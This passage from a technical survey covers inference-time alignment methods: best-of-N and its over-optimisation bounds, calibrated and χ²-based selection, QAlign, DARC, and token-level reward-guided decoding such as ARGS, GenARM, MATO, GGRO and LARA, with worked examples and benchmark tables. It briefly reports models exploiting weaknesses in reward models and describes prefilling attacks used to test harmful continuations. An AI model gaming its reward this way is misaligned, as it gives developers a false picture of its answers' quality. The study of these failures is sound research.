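The first term reflects the risk that the pool contains nothing as good as π* would supply, and it shrinks as N grows. The second term is the harm from scoring errors. Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as probable as it was under the reference model, so it can amplify rare errors. It follows that the average size of the error on selected answers is at most √N times ε. Here is the bound for C = 4 and ε = 0.01:

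| N | Missing good answers | Scoring errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.184 | 0.100 | 0.28 |
| 240 | 0.077 | 0.155 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.316 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 1.000 | 1.00 |

The total is lowest at N ≈ 240. At N = 10,000 it equals the whole range of the reward, so the guarantee rules nothing out. A reward model would have an error of exactly 0.01 if it gave full marks to one worthless answer in 10,000 and scored every other answer correctly. The chance of drawing such an answer is 1% with 100 samples and 63% with 10,000.

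The figures show the shape of the curve but are not predictions, because they omit the constants and describe the worst case. In the example just given, the actual harm at N = 100 is about 0.01, a tenth of the bound. Huang and colleagues also prove that for some combinations of model and reward, best-of-N has regret of at least order ε^(2/3) for every N. The lowest regret any method can guarantee is of order ε√C, which is 0.02 in the example, compared with 0.23 for best-of-N.

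They tested the prediction on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For each problem, they generated about 20,000 answers with small open models and drew pools of different sizes from them, up to N = 8,192. With OASST, a reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, accuracy first rose above that of a single sample and then fell as N increased, even though the average OASST score of the selected answers kept rising. With Phi-3-Mini as the reference model, accuracy at N = 8,192 was 5.6% lower than without any selection. The three larger reward models still improved accuracy at that N, so the quality of the reward model matters at least as much as the number of samples.

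### Limiting how far a score can raise an answer

Huang and colleagues propose a remedy called InferenceTimePessimism, which separates the size of the pool from the strength of the selection. It replaces the KL penalty with one based on the χ² divergence, which is half the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² over ordinary samples. This penalty grows faster when an answer becomes many times more probable than before. The resulting target distribution is

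π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · max(0, (r(x,y) − λ)/β)

where λ is a cut-off that makes the probabilities sum to one. An answer's weight rises in a straight line above the cut-off, whereas in the tilted distribution it rises exponentially. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw N answers, score them, and choose λ so that the average weight in this sample is 1.
2. Compute M, the weight that an answer with the highest possible reward would have.
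3. Go through a second batch of answers one at a time, accepting each with a probability equal to its weight divided by M, and return the first one accepted.
4. If the batch runs out, return one more ordinary sample.

In the recipe example with β = 1, the cut-off is −0.5 and the weights of A, B and C are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The algorithm accepts A 20% of the time, B 60% of the time and C always, so it returns them with probabilities 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25. C becomes 2.5 times as likely as before, compared with 3.4 times in the tilted distribution with the same β.

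The straight line also reduces the number of samples needed. For rewards between 0 and 1, that number grows roughly as 1/β, whereas the same accept-or-reject procedure can need exp(1/β) samples for the tilted distribution. With C = 4 and ε = 0.01, the recommended β is about 0.005, which means about 200 samples for the straight line and as many as e²⁰⁰ for the tilted distribution. This β also gives regret of the best possible order, ε√C. For any fixed β, adding samples cannot push the regret above a fixed limit.

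The table shows the percentage change in Phi-3-Mini's accuracy on GSM8K, with margins of about one point:

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

The new method prevents the damage from a poor reward model and makes little difference with a good one. The comparison also gives it an advantage, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for each case but left N at 8,192 for best-of-N. Choosing β well requires some knowledge of C and ε, which vary by prompt and which developers seldom know. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that many of the differences across their three tasks are not statistically significant. They suggest this is because answers to these problems are simply right or wrong, and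 under their theory a well-chosen N is close to optimal in that case.

Block, who co-wrote the paper, has since argued that the case against best-of-N depends on how one measures success. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, point out that doubling every reward changes the squared error but not which answer wins. For a conversation or a story, we also observe only which of two answers someone prefers, not a true numerical reward. They therefore measure a reward model's error by how often it misjudges pairs of ordinary answers, and the quality of the result by how often it beats an ordinary answer. On these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal, and the χ² method can be arbitrarily worse. A large N can still cause over-optimisation. Their variant avoids this by penalising only the part of an answer's new probability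 that exceeds M times its original probability, for a chosen M.

The two results are compatible, and which is more relevant depends on how much harm a bad answer can do. A win rate counts a slightly clumsy recipe and a recipe with an ingredient the user is allergic to as one loss each. For style this seems harmless, and comparisons are easier to collect than numerical ratings. When some mistakes are much worse than others, the average true reward is the better measure, and a low rate of misjudged pairs does not guarantee a good average.

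### Choosing the amount of selection by calibration

Khalaf and colleagues keep the simple selection rule and try to find the right setting for it. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, needs a set of answers for which both the reward model's score and the true reward are known. It converts the scores to percentiles and then calculates how the average true reward would change with N. For best-of-N, it looks for the N at which

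average of r_true(u) · (1/N + ln u) = 0

where u is the percentile of the selected answer and the average is over the answers that best-of-N would return. At this point, a slightly larger N would neither help nor hurt. In the example above where the top 5% of answers are worthless, the solution is 3.94, which rounds to 4.

HedgeTune can also tune two gentler selection rules. Soft best-of-N picks among the N candidates at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β), so it does not always choose the top answer. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives a tighter regret bound for soft than for ordinary best-of-N when the reward model is prone to over-optimisation, and its experiment shows a benefit with a weak reward model. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs ordinary best-of-N with that many samples. If the rewards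 are uniformly distributed, the result is almost identical to a tilted distribution, with a KL divergence at most 0.007 higher for the same average reward. Developers can make any rewards uniform by converting them to percentiles, but the result then closely matches a distribution tilted by rank, so an answer far better than the runner-up gets no more credit than one that is barely better.

Best-of-Poisson follows the reward model more closely as μ grows, so it can still over-optimise. Calibration prevents this, but it assumes access to the true reward. In the main experiment, Khalaf and colleagues used a larger reward model, AlpacaRM, as the "true" reward and trained small models of 44 million parameters to imitate its preferences, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong. They scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where the true reward rose and then fell, the calibrated settings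 stopped at the peak. In some runs the small model's scores conflicted with AlpacaRM's from the start, and the best choice was to do no selection.

A service could do this calibration once for all its users, with human raters or an expensive reward model. Calibrating for one person would require that person's ratings of many answers. Huang and colleagues' analysis implies that a setting that is right on average can also be wrong for particular prompts, since coverage and error differ between prompts.

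### Sampling from a fixed target

Faria and Smith's method, QAlign, uses extra computation to get closer to a tilted distribution with a fixed β. It revises one answer repeatedly:

1. Draw a complete answer from the reference model.
2. Pick a random position in the current answer, keep the text before it, and let the model write a new ending.
3. Compare the rewards. Accept the new version with probability min(1, exp((r_new − r_old)/β) · length_old/length_new), and otherwise keep the old one.
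4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, recording the current answer each time.

When the current and new versions are equally long, the method always accepts the new one if its reward is higher. If its reward is lower by 1 and β = 1, the method accepts it 37% of the time. The method is a form of Metropolis–Hastings, a standard sampling algorithm. Because the reference model writes the new endings, its probabilities cancel out of the acceptance rule, leaving only the rewards and the lengths. The length ratio is needed because a longer answer has more positions where it can be cut. In the long run, the recorded answers follow the tilted distribution.

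QAlign then returns the recorded answer that agrees most with the others. For mathematics, it takes a vote on the final result. For open-ended text, it chooses the answer with the highest average ROUGE overlap with the rest.

Faria and Smith compared best-of-N with QAlign on GSM8K, using Llama 3.1 8B, a reward model trained for mathematics, and up to 4,096 solutions per problem. Best-of-N was ahead for a time, but then its error rate began to rise while QAlign's kept falling. The rise began sooner with a general-purpose reward model. The next table gives accuracy on five benchmarks with 1,024 samples from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. The benchmarks cover mathematics, knowledge, truthfulness and following detailed instructions (IFEval).

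| Method | Average of five benchmarks | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 53.5 | 59.3 |
| Agreement among ordinary samples, no reward model | 62.3 | 72.6 |
| Agreement weighted by reward | 59.2 | 49.5 |
| QAlign | 67.1 | 75.4 |

Most of QAlign's lead over best-of-N on IFEval comes from choosing by agreement. Choosing by agreement among ordinary samples, without a reward, scores 13 points higher than best-of-N, and reward-guided sampling adds about 3 more. But agreement is a questionable rule for a user with unusual tastes. In the recipe example with β = 1, the most common answer in the tilted distribution is B, although the user likes C best.

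A fixed target prevents the steady drift that harms best-of-N, but if β is too small, the target itself is over-optimised. Faria and Smith set β so that the method accepted about half of its proposals on 128 mathematics problems, and used the same value for every benchmark. That acceptance rate keeps the sampler moving, but it does not measure how far to trust the reward. Huang and colleagues also note that in some cases no choice of β lets the tilted distribution reach their best possible regret. Convergence also takes time, because each step keeps the beginning of the previous answer, so a poor opening can survive many revisions.

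### Avoiding answers that divide people

The methods so far treat the true reward of an answer as a single number. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, instead treat it as a range of ratings from different people. DARC takes a fixed set of candidates and selects the one with the highest value of

V(y) = −(1/α) · ln(average over raters of exp(−α·rating))

The parameter α sets how much low ratings count. Suppose four people all rate one answer 7, and rate another 10, 10, 10 and 2. The second has the higher average, 8 against 7. But with α = 1 its value is 3.4, because the single rating of 2 dominates the sum, and DARC returns the first answer. With α = 0.1, the second answer's value is 7.3, and DARC returns it instead. The gap between the average and V is called the risk premium. One variant of DARC excludes candidates whose premium is above a set limit, and another subtracts a multiple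 of the premium from V. A third returns the candidate with the smallest spread among those whose value is close to the highest.

The theoretical guarantee assumes several independent human ratings of every candidate, which a deployed system would almost never have. Zou and colleagues instead reword each candidate several times, score every version with a reward model, and use the variation in the scores to estimate disagreement among raters. For the answers that best-of-N chose, the rank correlation between this estimate and actual disagreement was 0.65, falling to 0.41 after controlling for the answer's length and average score. Of the 100 prompts with the most human disagreement, 64 were also among the 100 with the highest estimates, compared with 20 expected by chance.

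In the human evaluation, the third variant had an average rating of 8.08, compared with 7.56 for ordinary best-of-N and 7.79 for Best-of-Poisson with HedgeTune. For the worst tenth of prompts, its average was 7.62, compared with 6.73 for best-of-N. The gain came mostly from prompts on which people disagreed. Against best-of-N, DARC won 11 comparisons, lost 9 and tied 80 on the 20% of prompts with the least disagreement, and won 51, lost 4 and tied 45 on the 20% with the most.

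It is less clear that DARC works by anticipating human disagreement. Rewording an answer leaves its content unchanged, so the variation in scores mainly shows whether the reward model is reacting to phrasing. If an answer scored high because of a lucky phrase, its scores would vary widely, and avoiding it would help even if everyone had the same taste. The test may also miss an answer that divides people over its substance. DARC suits a system that doesn't know who is asking, but choosing the uncontroversial 7 is a mistake for a known user who would have given the second answer in the example a 10.

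### Learning the reward from limited data

All these results take the reward model as given. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, ask when a system can learn from a finite amount of data to select good answers. In their setting, each answer is either acceptable or not, and the reference model produces an acceptable one with probability at least γ. Generating an acceptable answer is then easier than recognising it. A pool of (1/γ)·ln(1/f) candidates is enough to contain an acceptable answer in all but at most a fraction f of cases. For γ = 0.25 and f = 0.01, that is 19 candidates.

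Whether selection can be learned from finite data depends on the set of reward functions that might be the true one. Consider a list of prompts, each with two answers. Suppose that for every way of marking one answer in each pair as good and the other as bad, some function in the set agrees with all the marks. Then knowing the marks for some pairs doesn't help predict the rest. The alignment dimension is the length of the longest list for which this holds. Hanneke and colleagues prove that finite data is enough exactly when this dimension is finite.

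The proof also shows that learning a fixed yes-or-no reward and then applying it can fail where comparing answers directly succeeds. Suppose answers are numbered from best to worst, and each prompt has a different, unknown passing mark. The model is equally likely to produce the last answer that passes or the first that fails. A reward function learned from other prompts does not reveal the passing mark for a new one, but a selector that compares both candidates can choose the one with the lower number. A cautious rule that accepts only answers approved by every remaining reward function works in this example but fails in others because there may be no such candidate.

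Their algorithm therefore learns to compare two answers. It then compares every pair of candidates, gives a point to the winner of each comparison, and returns the answer with the most points. For k candidates and a failure rate f, the number of training prompts it needs grows roughly as k²/f times the alignment dimension. With 22 candidates and a failure rate of 1%, k²/f is about 48,000, and each training prompt requires labeling all 22 answers as acceptable or not. This is an upper bound, and better methods may need less, but it is far more feedback than one user would give.

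The argument against first learning a reward applies only to yes-or-no rewards. In the numbered example, a reward model that gave higher scores to lower numbers would choose correctly every time, so the result does not rule out ordinary best-of-N with a numerical score. Hanneke and colleagues leave open the case closest to practice, in which the true reward is a number and the data consist of choices between two answers.

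## Steering each token with a reward model

Reward-guided decoding uses the reward at every step to change the probabilities of the next token, which requires access to the full logits. The model then writes a single answer that leans towards the user's preference from the start. Best-of-N uses the reward only on complete answers, so it can only choose among those the model has already written.

### Adding a reward to each candidate token

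Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, put the method in its simplest form. At each step, the decoder does the following:

1. It takes the k tokens that the reference model considers most probable, usually ten.
2. It appends each candidate v in turn to the text so far and has a reward model score the result.
3. It adds the two judgements together, giving the reward a weight w.
4. It picks the candidate with the highest total, or draws one at random with probability proportional to exp(total).

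The total in step 3 is

score(v) = log π_ref(v | text so far) + w · r(text so far, v)

so w plays the part that 1/β plays in the tilted distribution. Suppose a user who likes short answers asks how long to boil an egg, and the model has written "Boil it for eight minutes". The numbers below are invented.

| Next token | Probability | Log probability | Reward | Score, w = 1 | Score, w = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
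| comma | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.2 | −0.49 | −0.39 |
| "and" | 0.3 | −1.20 | 0.4 | −0.80 | −0.60 |
| full stop | 0.2 | −1.61 | 1.0 | −0.61 | −0.11 |

With w = 1 the comma still has the highest score, so the answer continues, but raising w to 1.5 puts the full stop first. Sampling with w = 1.5 would choose the full stop 42% of the time, the comma 32% and "and" 26%.

Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on HH-RLHF, a public collection of human choices between more and less helpful or harmless answers. ARGS raised the average reward by 19.6% over greedy decoding, but the scores came from the same reward model used for steering. GPT-4 rated the ARGS answer at least as good as the greedy one for 64% of 300 prompts, but at least as good as one from ordinary random sampling for only 54 to 55%. Raising w increased the average reward up to a point, then lowered it. The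 researchers suspect that a large w favors tokens that score well immediately but lead to a worse answer later.

### Judging an answer before it is finished

In the example, the reward model has to score the unfinished answer "Boil it for eight minutes and", but it was trained only on people's choices between finished answers. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that this kind of training puts no constraint on the scores of unfinished answers. A reward model that gave 0 to every unfinished answer and the right reward to every finished one would fit the training data perfectly, but it would guide only the last token. Real networks apply some of what they learn to partial text, which may be why ARGS helps at all, but the training doesn't guarantee this.

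The tilted distribution determines what the score of an unfinished answer ought to be:

V = β · log(average of exp(r/β) over the endings the reference model would write)

If half of those endings earn a reward of 2 and half earn 0, the average reward is 1, the best possible reward is 2, and V is 1.43 with β = 1. If only one ending in a hundred earns the 2, the average drops to 0.02 and V drops to 0.06, but the best possible reward is still 2.

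Several methods estimate V or something close to it. Transfer-Q writes a 20-token continuation for each of ten candidates before choosing one token, so it generates about 200 tokens for every one it keeps. CD-Q, as Chittepu and colleagues describe it, trains a helper to predict the average future reward, but the average underrates an opening that could lead to a very good answer. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) trains a reward model to score an unfinished answer by its best possible ending. This overrates an opening whose good endings are rare, because the reference model still has to write the ending and is unlikely to produce a good one.

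Rashid and colleagues train the reward model directly on the openings of answers. If a person preferred one answer to another, their method treats the first i tokens of the preferred answer as preferable to the first i tokens of the other, for every i. With enough data, the resulting score predicts which opening is more likely to lead to the preferred answer. Chittepu and colleagues object that an opening may not deserve the label of the whole answer, since two answers may differ only in a mistake at the end. Rashid and colleagues also prove that a decoder using this score samples from a ratio of two tilted distributions, one for each of two lengths, so it does not match any single tilted distribution.

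Training on openings doesn't reduce the number of calls to the reward model. With ten candidates per step, a 128-token answer needs 1,280 scores.

### A reward model that outputs next-token rewards

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, address both problems by using a language model as the reward model. They define the reward of an answer as the log of its probability under this second model, π_r, which splits into one term per token:

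r(x,y) = log π_r(y₁|x) + log π_r(y₂|x, y₁) + …

Training uses the same pairs of finished answers and the same Bradley–Terry formula as before. It pushes the total for the chosen answer above the total for the rejected one, and the network learns how to divide the total among the tokens. A single pass through π_r then gives a reward for every token in the vocabulary, and the decoder samples from

π(v) ∝ π_ref(v) · π_r(v)^λ

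where λ = 1/β and both probabilities depend on the text so far. If π_r gives the comma, "and" and the full stop in the egg example 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, then with λ = 1 the new probabilities are 0.36, 0.21 and 0.43.

Xu and colleagues show that writing a reward as a log-probability loses no generality. For any reward r, subtracting the log of the sum of exp(r) over all answers to the prompt gives a proper log-probability. The amount subtracted is the same for every answer, so it changes neither the preferences nor the tilted distribution.

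The sampling rule is still an approximation. Suppose an answer has two tokens, and both models consider the openings "Yes" and "No" equally likely. After "Yes", both models put 90% on the same second token and 10% on the same alternative. After "No", each puts 90% on the token to which the other gives 10%. With λ = 1, the tilted distribution over whole answers starts with "Yes" 82% of the time, because the two models agree about what follows it. The token-by-token rule starts with "Yes" only 50% of the time, because it chooses the first token without accounting for the second.

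The approximation did well in experiments by Xu and colleagues, who compared four decoding methods against a model fine-tuned by DPO. All used the same 7-billion-parameter LLaMA base, and GPT-4 judged their responses to 300 HH-RLHF prompts. One of the four methods, CARDS, samples short segments and keeps those that score well.

| Method | Wins against DPO | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 24.4% | 4.9% | 70.7% |
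| Transfer-Q | 31.0% | 5.4% | 63.6% |
| CARDS | 37.9% | 8.1% | 54.0% |
| GenARM | 48.0% | 6.9% | 45.1% |

GenARM generated text about as fast as ARGS, and Transfer-Q took 18 times as long.

The reward model can be much smaller than the model it steers. Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and used it to guide Tülu 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They compared the guided models with versions of the same models trained by DPO on UltraFeedback. On the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, the guided model beat the DPO version at 7 billion parameters and nearly matched it at 13 billion. At 70 billion, it closed more than 70% of the gap between the unguided model and the DPO version. It also beat best-of-16 at every size. ARGS often produced gibberish in the longer answers.

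Multiplying two models' probabilities is simple only if both models divide text into the same tokens. TITA, introduced in *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), relaxes this requirement. It turns the reward model's most probable tokens back into text, splits that text with the other model's tokenizer, and carries the probabilities over to the resulting tokens. This let a reward model with 1.5 billion parameters guide vision-language models with up to 27.5 billion. The reward favored accurate descriptions of images, so the result is better evidence for the technique than for its use in adapting to personal taste.

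*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) takes the token reward from a model already trained with DPO, so it supplements fine-tuning rather than replacing it. At each step, it chooses the token with the highest ratio of probability after DPO to probability before. Used alone, this rule would favor junk. A token that rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand has a ratio of 100, while a sensible token that rises from 0.3 to 0.6 has a ratio of 2. The method therefore considers only tokens whose probability after DPO is at least a fraction α of the most probable token's. If α is 0.1 and the highest probability is 0.6, the cut-off is 0.06, which excludes the junk token. For one Llama model on UltraFeedback prompts, the method's average score from the judging reward model was 2.21, compared with 0.68 for greedy decoding from the DPO model and 0.85 for best-of-2.

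### Setting the weights for each user

So far there has been one reward, shared by all users. To make the steering personal, one can train a separate reward model for each quality that users care about and let each user set the mixture. GenARM does this by multiplying in one factor per quality:

π(v) ∝ π_ref(v) · π₁(v)^λ₁ · π₂(v)^λ₂ · π₃(v)^λ₃

Suppose one reward model favors brevity, another expertise and a third warmth. A user asks about a blood test, and the language model has written "Your iron level is". The brevity model would favor "low", which can end the sentence. The expertise model would favor "below", which leads to "below the reference range", and the warmth model would favor "a", which leads to "a little low, which is common".

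| Next token | Reference | Brevity model | Expertise model | Warmth model | User 1 | User 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "low" | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| "below" | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| "a" | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.32 |

User 1 gives brevity a weight of 0.8 and warmth 0.2. User 2 gives expertise and warmth 0.5 each. The developer trains the three models once and switches between users by changing only the exponents.

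Xu and colleagues tested the idea with two qualities, helpfulness and harmlessness, on a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model. As they varied the weight given to each, GenARM combined the two better than averaging the parameters of two fine-tuned models did. It did about as well as reinforcement learning that required a new training run for every mixture. In one example, the models were asked how to post a tweet that seems to come from the president. A model fine-tuned for helpfulness explained how, and one fine-tuned for harmlessness refused. GenARM with equal weights advised against impersonation and suggested a parody account.

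*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) introduces MOD, which mixes the outputs of several language models, each fine-tuned for one objective. The paper acknowledges that sampling token by token from a distribution defined over whole answers may degrade the result, as in the "Yes" and "No" example. GenARM has to run another model at every step for each extra objective, while *PARM* (2025) uses a single reward model for all of them. According to *UniARM* (2026), PARM keeps a set of parameters for each objective within that model and mixes them according to the user's weights.

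All these systems need training data for every quality in advance, so a user can adjust only the qualities the developer thought of, such as brevity. *PAD* (2024) trains one personalised reward model that separates a description of the preference from the general task of predicting rewards. The paper reports that this model generalises to preferences absent from its training and can steer different language models without retraining.

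### When the preferences conflict

Multiplying probabilities favors tokens that are reasonably likely under every model. Suppose the brevity model gives the full stop 0.70, "because" 0.01 and "and" 0.29, while a model that favors detail gives them 0.01, 0.70 and 0.29. With equal weights of 0.5 and a reference model that gives all three equal probability, "and" gets 63% of the probability and the other two get 18% each. This is sensible if "and" leads to a short explanation, but it can also produce an answer that continues without explaining anything.

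The effect of a weight also depends on how the reference model already writes. If it already writes warmly, a small weight on warmth may be more than enough, while a large weight on brevity may hardly shorten the answer. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) recalculates the weights for each block of text to help whichever objective is doing worst. On a set of values, rights and duties, this beat equal weights for every number of objectives tested, though the reward of the worst-served objective fell as objectives were added, up to ten. Helping the worst-served objective is reasonable when all the objectives matter equally, but it would be a poor rule for a user who cares mostly about brevity and only slightly about warmth.

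MATO, from Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, starts from the user's own weights and then adjusts them. It also needs no trained reward model, because it derives a stand-in for the reward from the frozen language model. At each step it works as follows:

1. Run the model without any preference, with all the preferences in the prompt, and with each preference alone.
2. For each preference k, compare how probable the answer so far is with and without that preference in the prompt. The log of this ratio, up to a constant factor, is the running reward R_k.
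3. Set the weight of preference k in proportion to (user's weight) · exp(−R_k/τ), so that neglected preferences gain weight.
4. Multiply the distributions for the single preferences, with these weights as exponents, by the distribution for all the preferences together.
5. Push the result further from the model's ordinary distribution in 80 small updates, then draw the token.

If two preferences start with weights of 0.5 and have running rewards of 1.0 and 0.2, then with τ = 1 their new weights are 0.31 and 0.69. With the settings Luo and colleagues chose, repeating the update in step 5 indefinitely would bring each token's score to its merged probability squared, divided by its ordinary probability. A token with a merged probability of 0.2 would score twice as high if its ordinary probability were 0.1 as it would if that probability were 0.2.

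The stand-in reward depends on how well the model understands the preference. Luo and colleagues say that it does not recover the true reward and that its values for different preferences are not on a common scale. In their comparison, its ordering of the preferences matched that of GPT-4o's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores 66 to 72% of the time.

The adjustment can also override the user's chosen weights. The running rewards are sums over all the tokens so far, so the gap between them can grow large in a long answer. If a user sets expertise to 0.9 and accessibility to 0.1, and the running reward for expertise gets ahead by 5 with τ = 1, the weights become 0.06 for expertise and 0.94 for accessibility. Luo and colleagues recognise that early imbalances persist in the sum. Replacing it with an average that gives older tokens progressively less weight raised the mean score from 2.76 to 2.88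 on 100 questions with a very small model.

Their main test has 945 questions, each with four preferences about things like tone, format and the reader's background knowledge. A judge scores the answer from 1 to 5 on each preference, and the answer meets a preference if it scores at least 3. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Judge | Met all four | Mean score | Lowest of the four |
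|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preferences given | GPT-4o | 34% | 3.36 | 2.04 |
| Preferences in the prompt | GPT-4o | 66% | 3.97 | 2.96 |
| MATO | GPT-4o | 73% | 4.08 | 3.22 |
| No preferences given | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21% | 2.88 | 1.76 |
| Preferences in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 3.39 | 2.32 |
| MATO | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 3.45 | 2.40 |

Most of the improvement comes from stating the preferences in the prompt. MATO adds a little, mainly for the preference that would otherwise score lowest, but under the stricter judge it did not increase the share of answers that met all four preferences. With two preferences, MATO's mean score was 4.33, compared with 4.31 for the prompt alone. With ten, the difference grew (3.15 compared with 2.97), but neither method handled that many preferences well.

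Weights matter more when the user wants a particular balance. Luo and colleagues varied the balance between helpfulness and humour in steps of 0.2 and measured both with separate reward models. Writing the weights into the prompt produced good answers, but they did not spread evenly between the two goals. MATO's answers followed the weights better. Answers from models trained for particular weights shifted most smoothly as the weights changed, but they scored lower overall, and some of these models exploited weaknesses in the reward models. A writer can often combine helpfulness and humour, so the test is weaker evidence about pairs such as brevity and completeness.

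### Intervening at a few uncertain positions

Most tokens in an answer are nearly settled by the words before them. GGRO, from Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, intervenes only where the model is unsure what comes next. It measures this by the entropy of the next-token distribution, −Σ p·log p, which is close to zero when one token dominates. Their preferred threshold in one test is 1.5, about the entropy of a choice among 4.5 equally likely tokens. The procedure has three steps:

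1. Let the model write until the entropy exceeds the threshold.
2. Use the gradient of the reward model to estimate how much each token in the vocabulary would raise the reward, and insert the most promising one.
3. Let the model continue to the next uncertain position. Repeat this a few times with newly chosen tokens, and keep the segment with the highest reward.

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and replacing one word with another is a large change, so the estimate in step 2 is rough. Step 3 compensates by scoring the text that results. (The formula in the paper has a minus sign that would select the token expected to lower the reward most, contrary to the description around it.)

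The inserted token can be one that the reference model was unlikely to choose. This matters when good answers are rare, as in a prefilling attack, where an attacker writes the opening words of a harmful answer and has the model continue. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored helpfulness.

| Method | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Helpfulness | MMLU-Pro accuracy |
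|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 54.0% | 6.0% | 8.03 | 44.1% |
| ARGS | 43.1% | 4.0% | 8.12 | 51.4% |
| Best-of-64 | 34.3% | 0.4% | 8.67 | 52.5% |
| GGRO | 26.2% | 3.6% | 8.75 | 54.0% |

When Lin and Zhang removed the gradient and sampled segments directly from the model, attacks succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 26% for the full method. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell by only about one point. The gradient therefore helps most when the model needs to depart from what it would otherwise write, and choosing among segments accounts for most of the gain elsewhere. With a 3-billion-parameter model and a weaker reward model, the attack success rate fell only from 67.8% to 59.4%, and helpfulness matched that of best-of-64.

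At the threshold of 1.5, inserted tokens made up 9.7% of an answer. Raising the threshold to 2.5 cut this to 3.1%, but 38% of attacks then succeeded on the 100 prompts in this test. More computation did not cause over-optimisation in the range tested. GGRO's accuracy on MMLU-Pro kept rising as the number of attempts per segment increased from one to eight, while best-of-N's accuracy peaked and then declined even as its reward kept rising.

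Lin and Zhang tested goals that users share, but matching a user's personal style may require changing different tokens. In the egg example, if the model gave a comma a 95% probability, the entropy would be low and GGRO would not change the token, even though a user who wants short answers needs a change there.

### Keeping a shared limit

A service that lets users set their own weights may still want to limit harm for everyone. LARA, the method of Chittepu and colleagues, subtracts a penalty from the reward:

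r(x,y) − m · c(x,y)

Here c is the score of a second model that estimates harm, and the multiplier m sets the price of harm in units of reward. Developers usually choose such a number by trial and error. With LARA, they state the highest average cost they will accept and compute m from a small set of prompts:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt from the reference model, and score each for reward and cost.
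2. For a trial value of m, weight each answer by exp((r − m·c)/β) and calculate the average cost.
3. Raise m if the average cost is above the limit, lower it if the cost is below, and repeat until the two match.

The search is quick because the average cost never rises as m increases. Suppose the model is equally likely to give a safe answer, with reward 0 and cost 0, or a risky one, with reward 2 and cost 1. With β = 1 and no penalty, the tilted distribution gives the risky answer a probability of 88%. To keep the average cost at 0.2, that probability must fall to 20%, which requires m = 3.39.

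The computed multiplier is right only for the reward used to compute it. If another user's weights double the reward of the risky answer to 4, the same m allows that answer 65% of the time, and meeting the limit would require m = 5.39. A service with adjustable weights would therefore need to recompute m for each mixture of weights, or choose an m high enough for the most extreme mixture. Chittepu and colleagues tested a single helpfulness reward, so they did not face this problem. Their limit also applies to the average over prompts, which allows a very harmful answer to one prompt if the answers to the others are safe enough.

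The calculation assumes a tilted distribution over whole answers. In tests with two 3-billion-parameter models, it also worked for best-of-N. Smaller values of m violated the limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. Chittepu and colleagues call the same m a heuristic for token-by-token decoding, which only approximates the tilted distribution.

Token-level steering did badly in their comparison. With Llama 3.2 3B and specialised scoring models, ARGS, CD-Q and the method of Rashid and colleagues all produced answers that were less helpful, but also less harmful, than the unguided model's. Best-of-N gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness of any test-time method. Xu and colleagues had found the reverse, with GenARM beating best-of-16, but the later comparison did not include GenARM and used different models, rewards and prompts. The ranking seems to depend heavily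 on how well the token-level reward predicts the quality of the finished answer.

The measured effect of m also depends on the judge. When GPT-4o-mini rated the same answers, changing m made almost no difference to best-of-N. Its ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised models. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini's ratings of both qualities reflect a general impression and so cannot show a trade-off between them. If so, ratings from a similar judge could fail to show the effect of a user's weights whenever the weighted qualities tend to go together.

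## Comparing the model's probabilities with and without the preference

MATO's stand-in reward measures how much more probable an answer becomes once the preference is in the prompt. Linear Alignment, Amulet and REAR use the same quantity in simpler ways. For a question x, a preference text u and an answer y, it is

d(y) = log π(y|x,u) − log π(y|x)

A positive d means that stating the preference makes the answer more likely, and a negative d means less likely. All three methods amplify this change, on the assumption that stating the preference shifts the model's probabilities in the right direction but too little. They need no training, because one frozen model supplies both probabilities.

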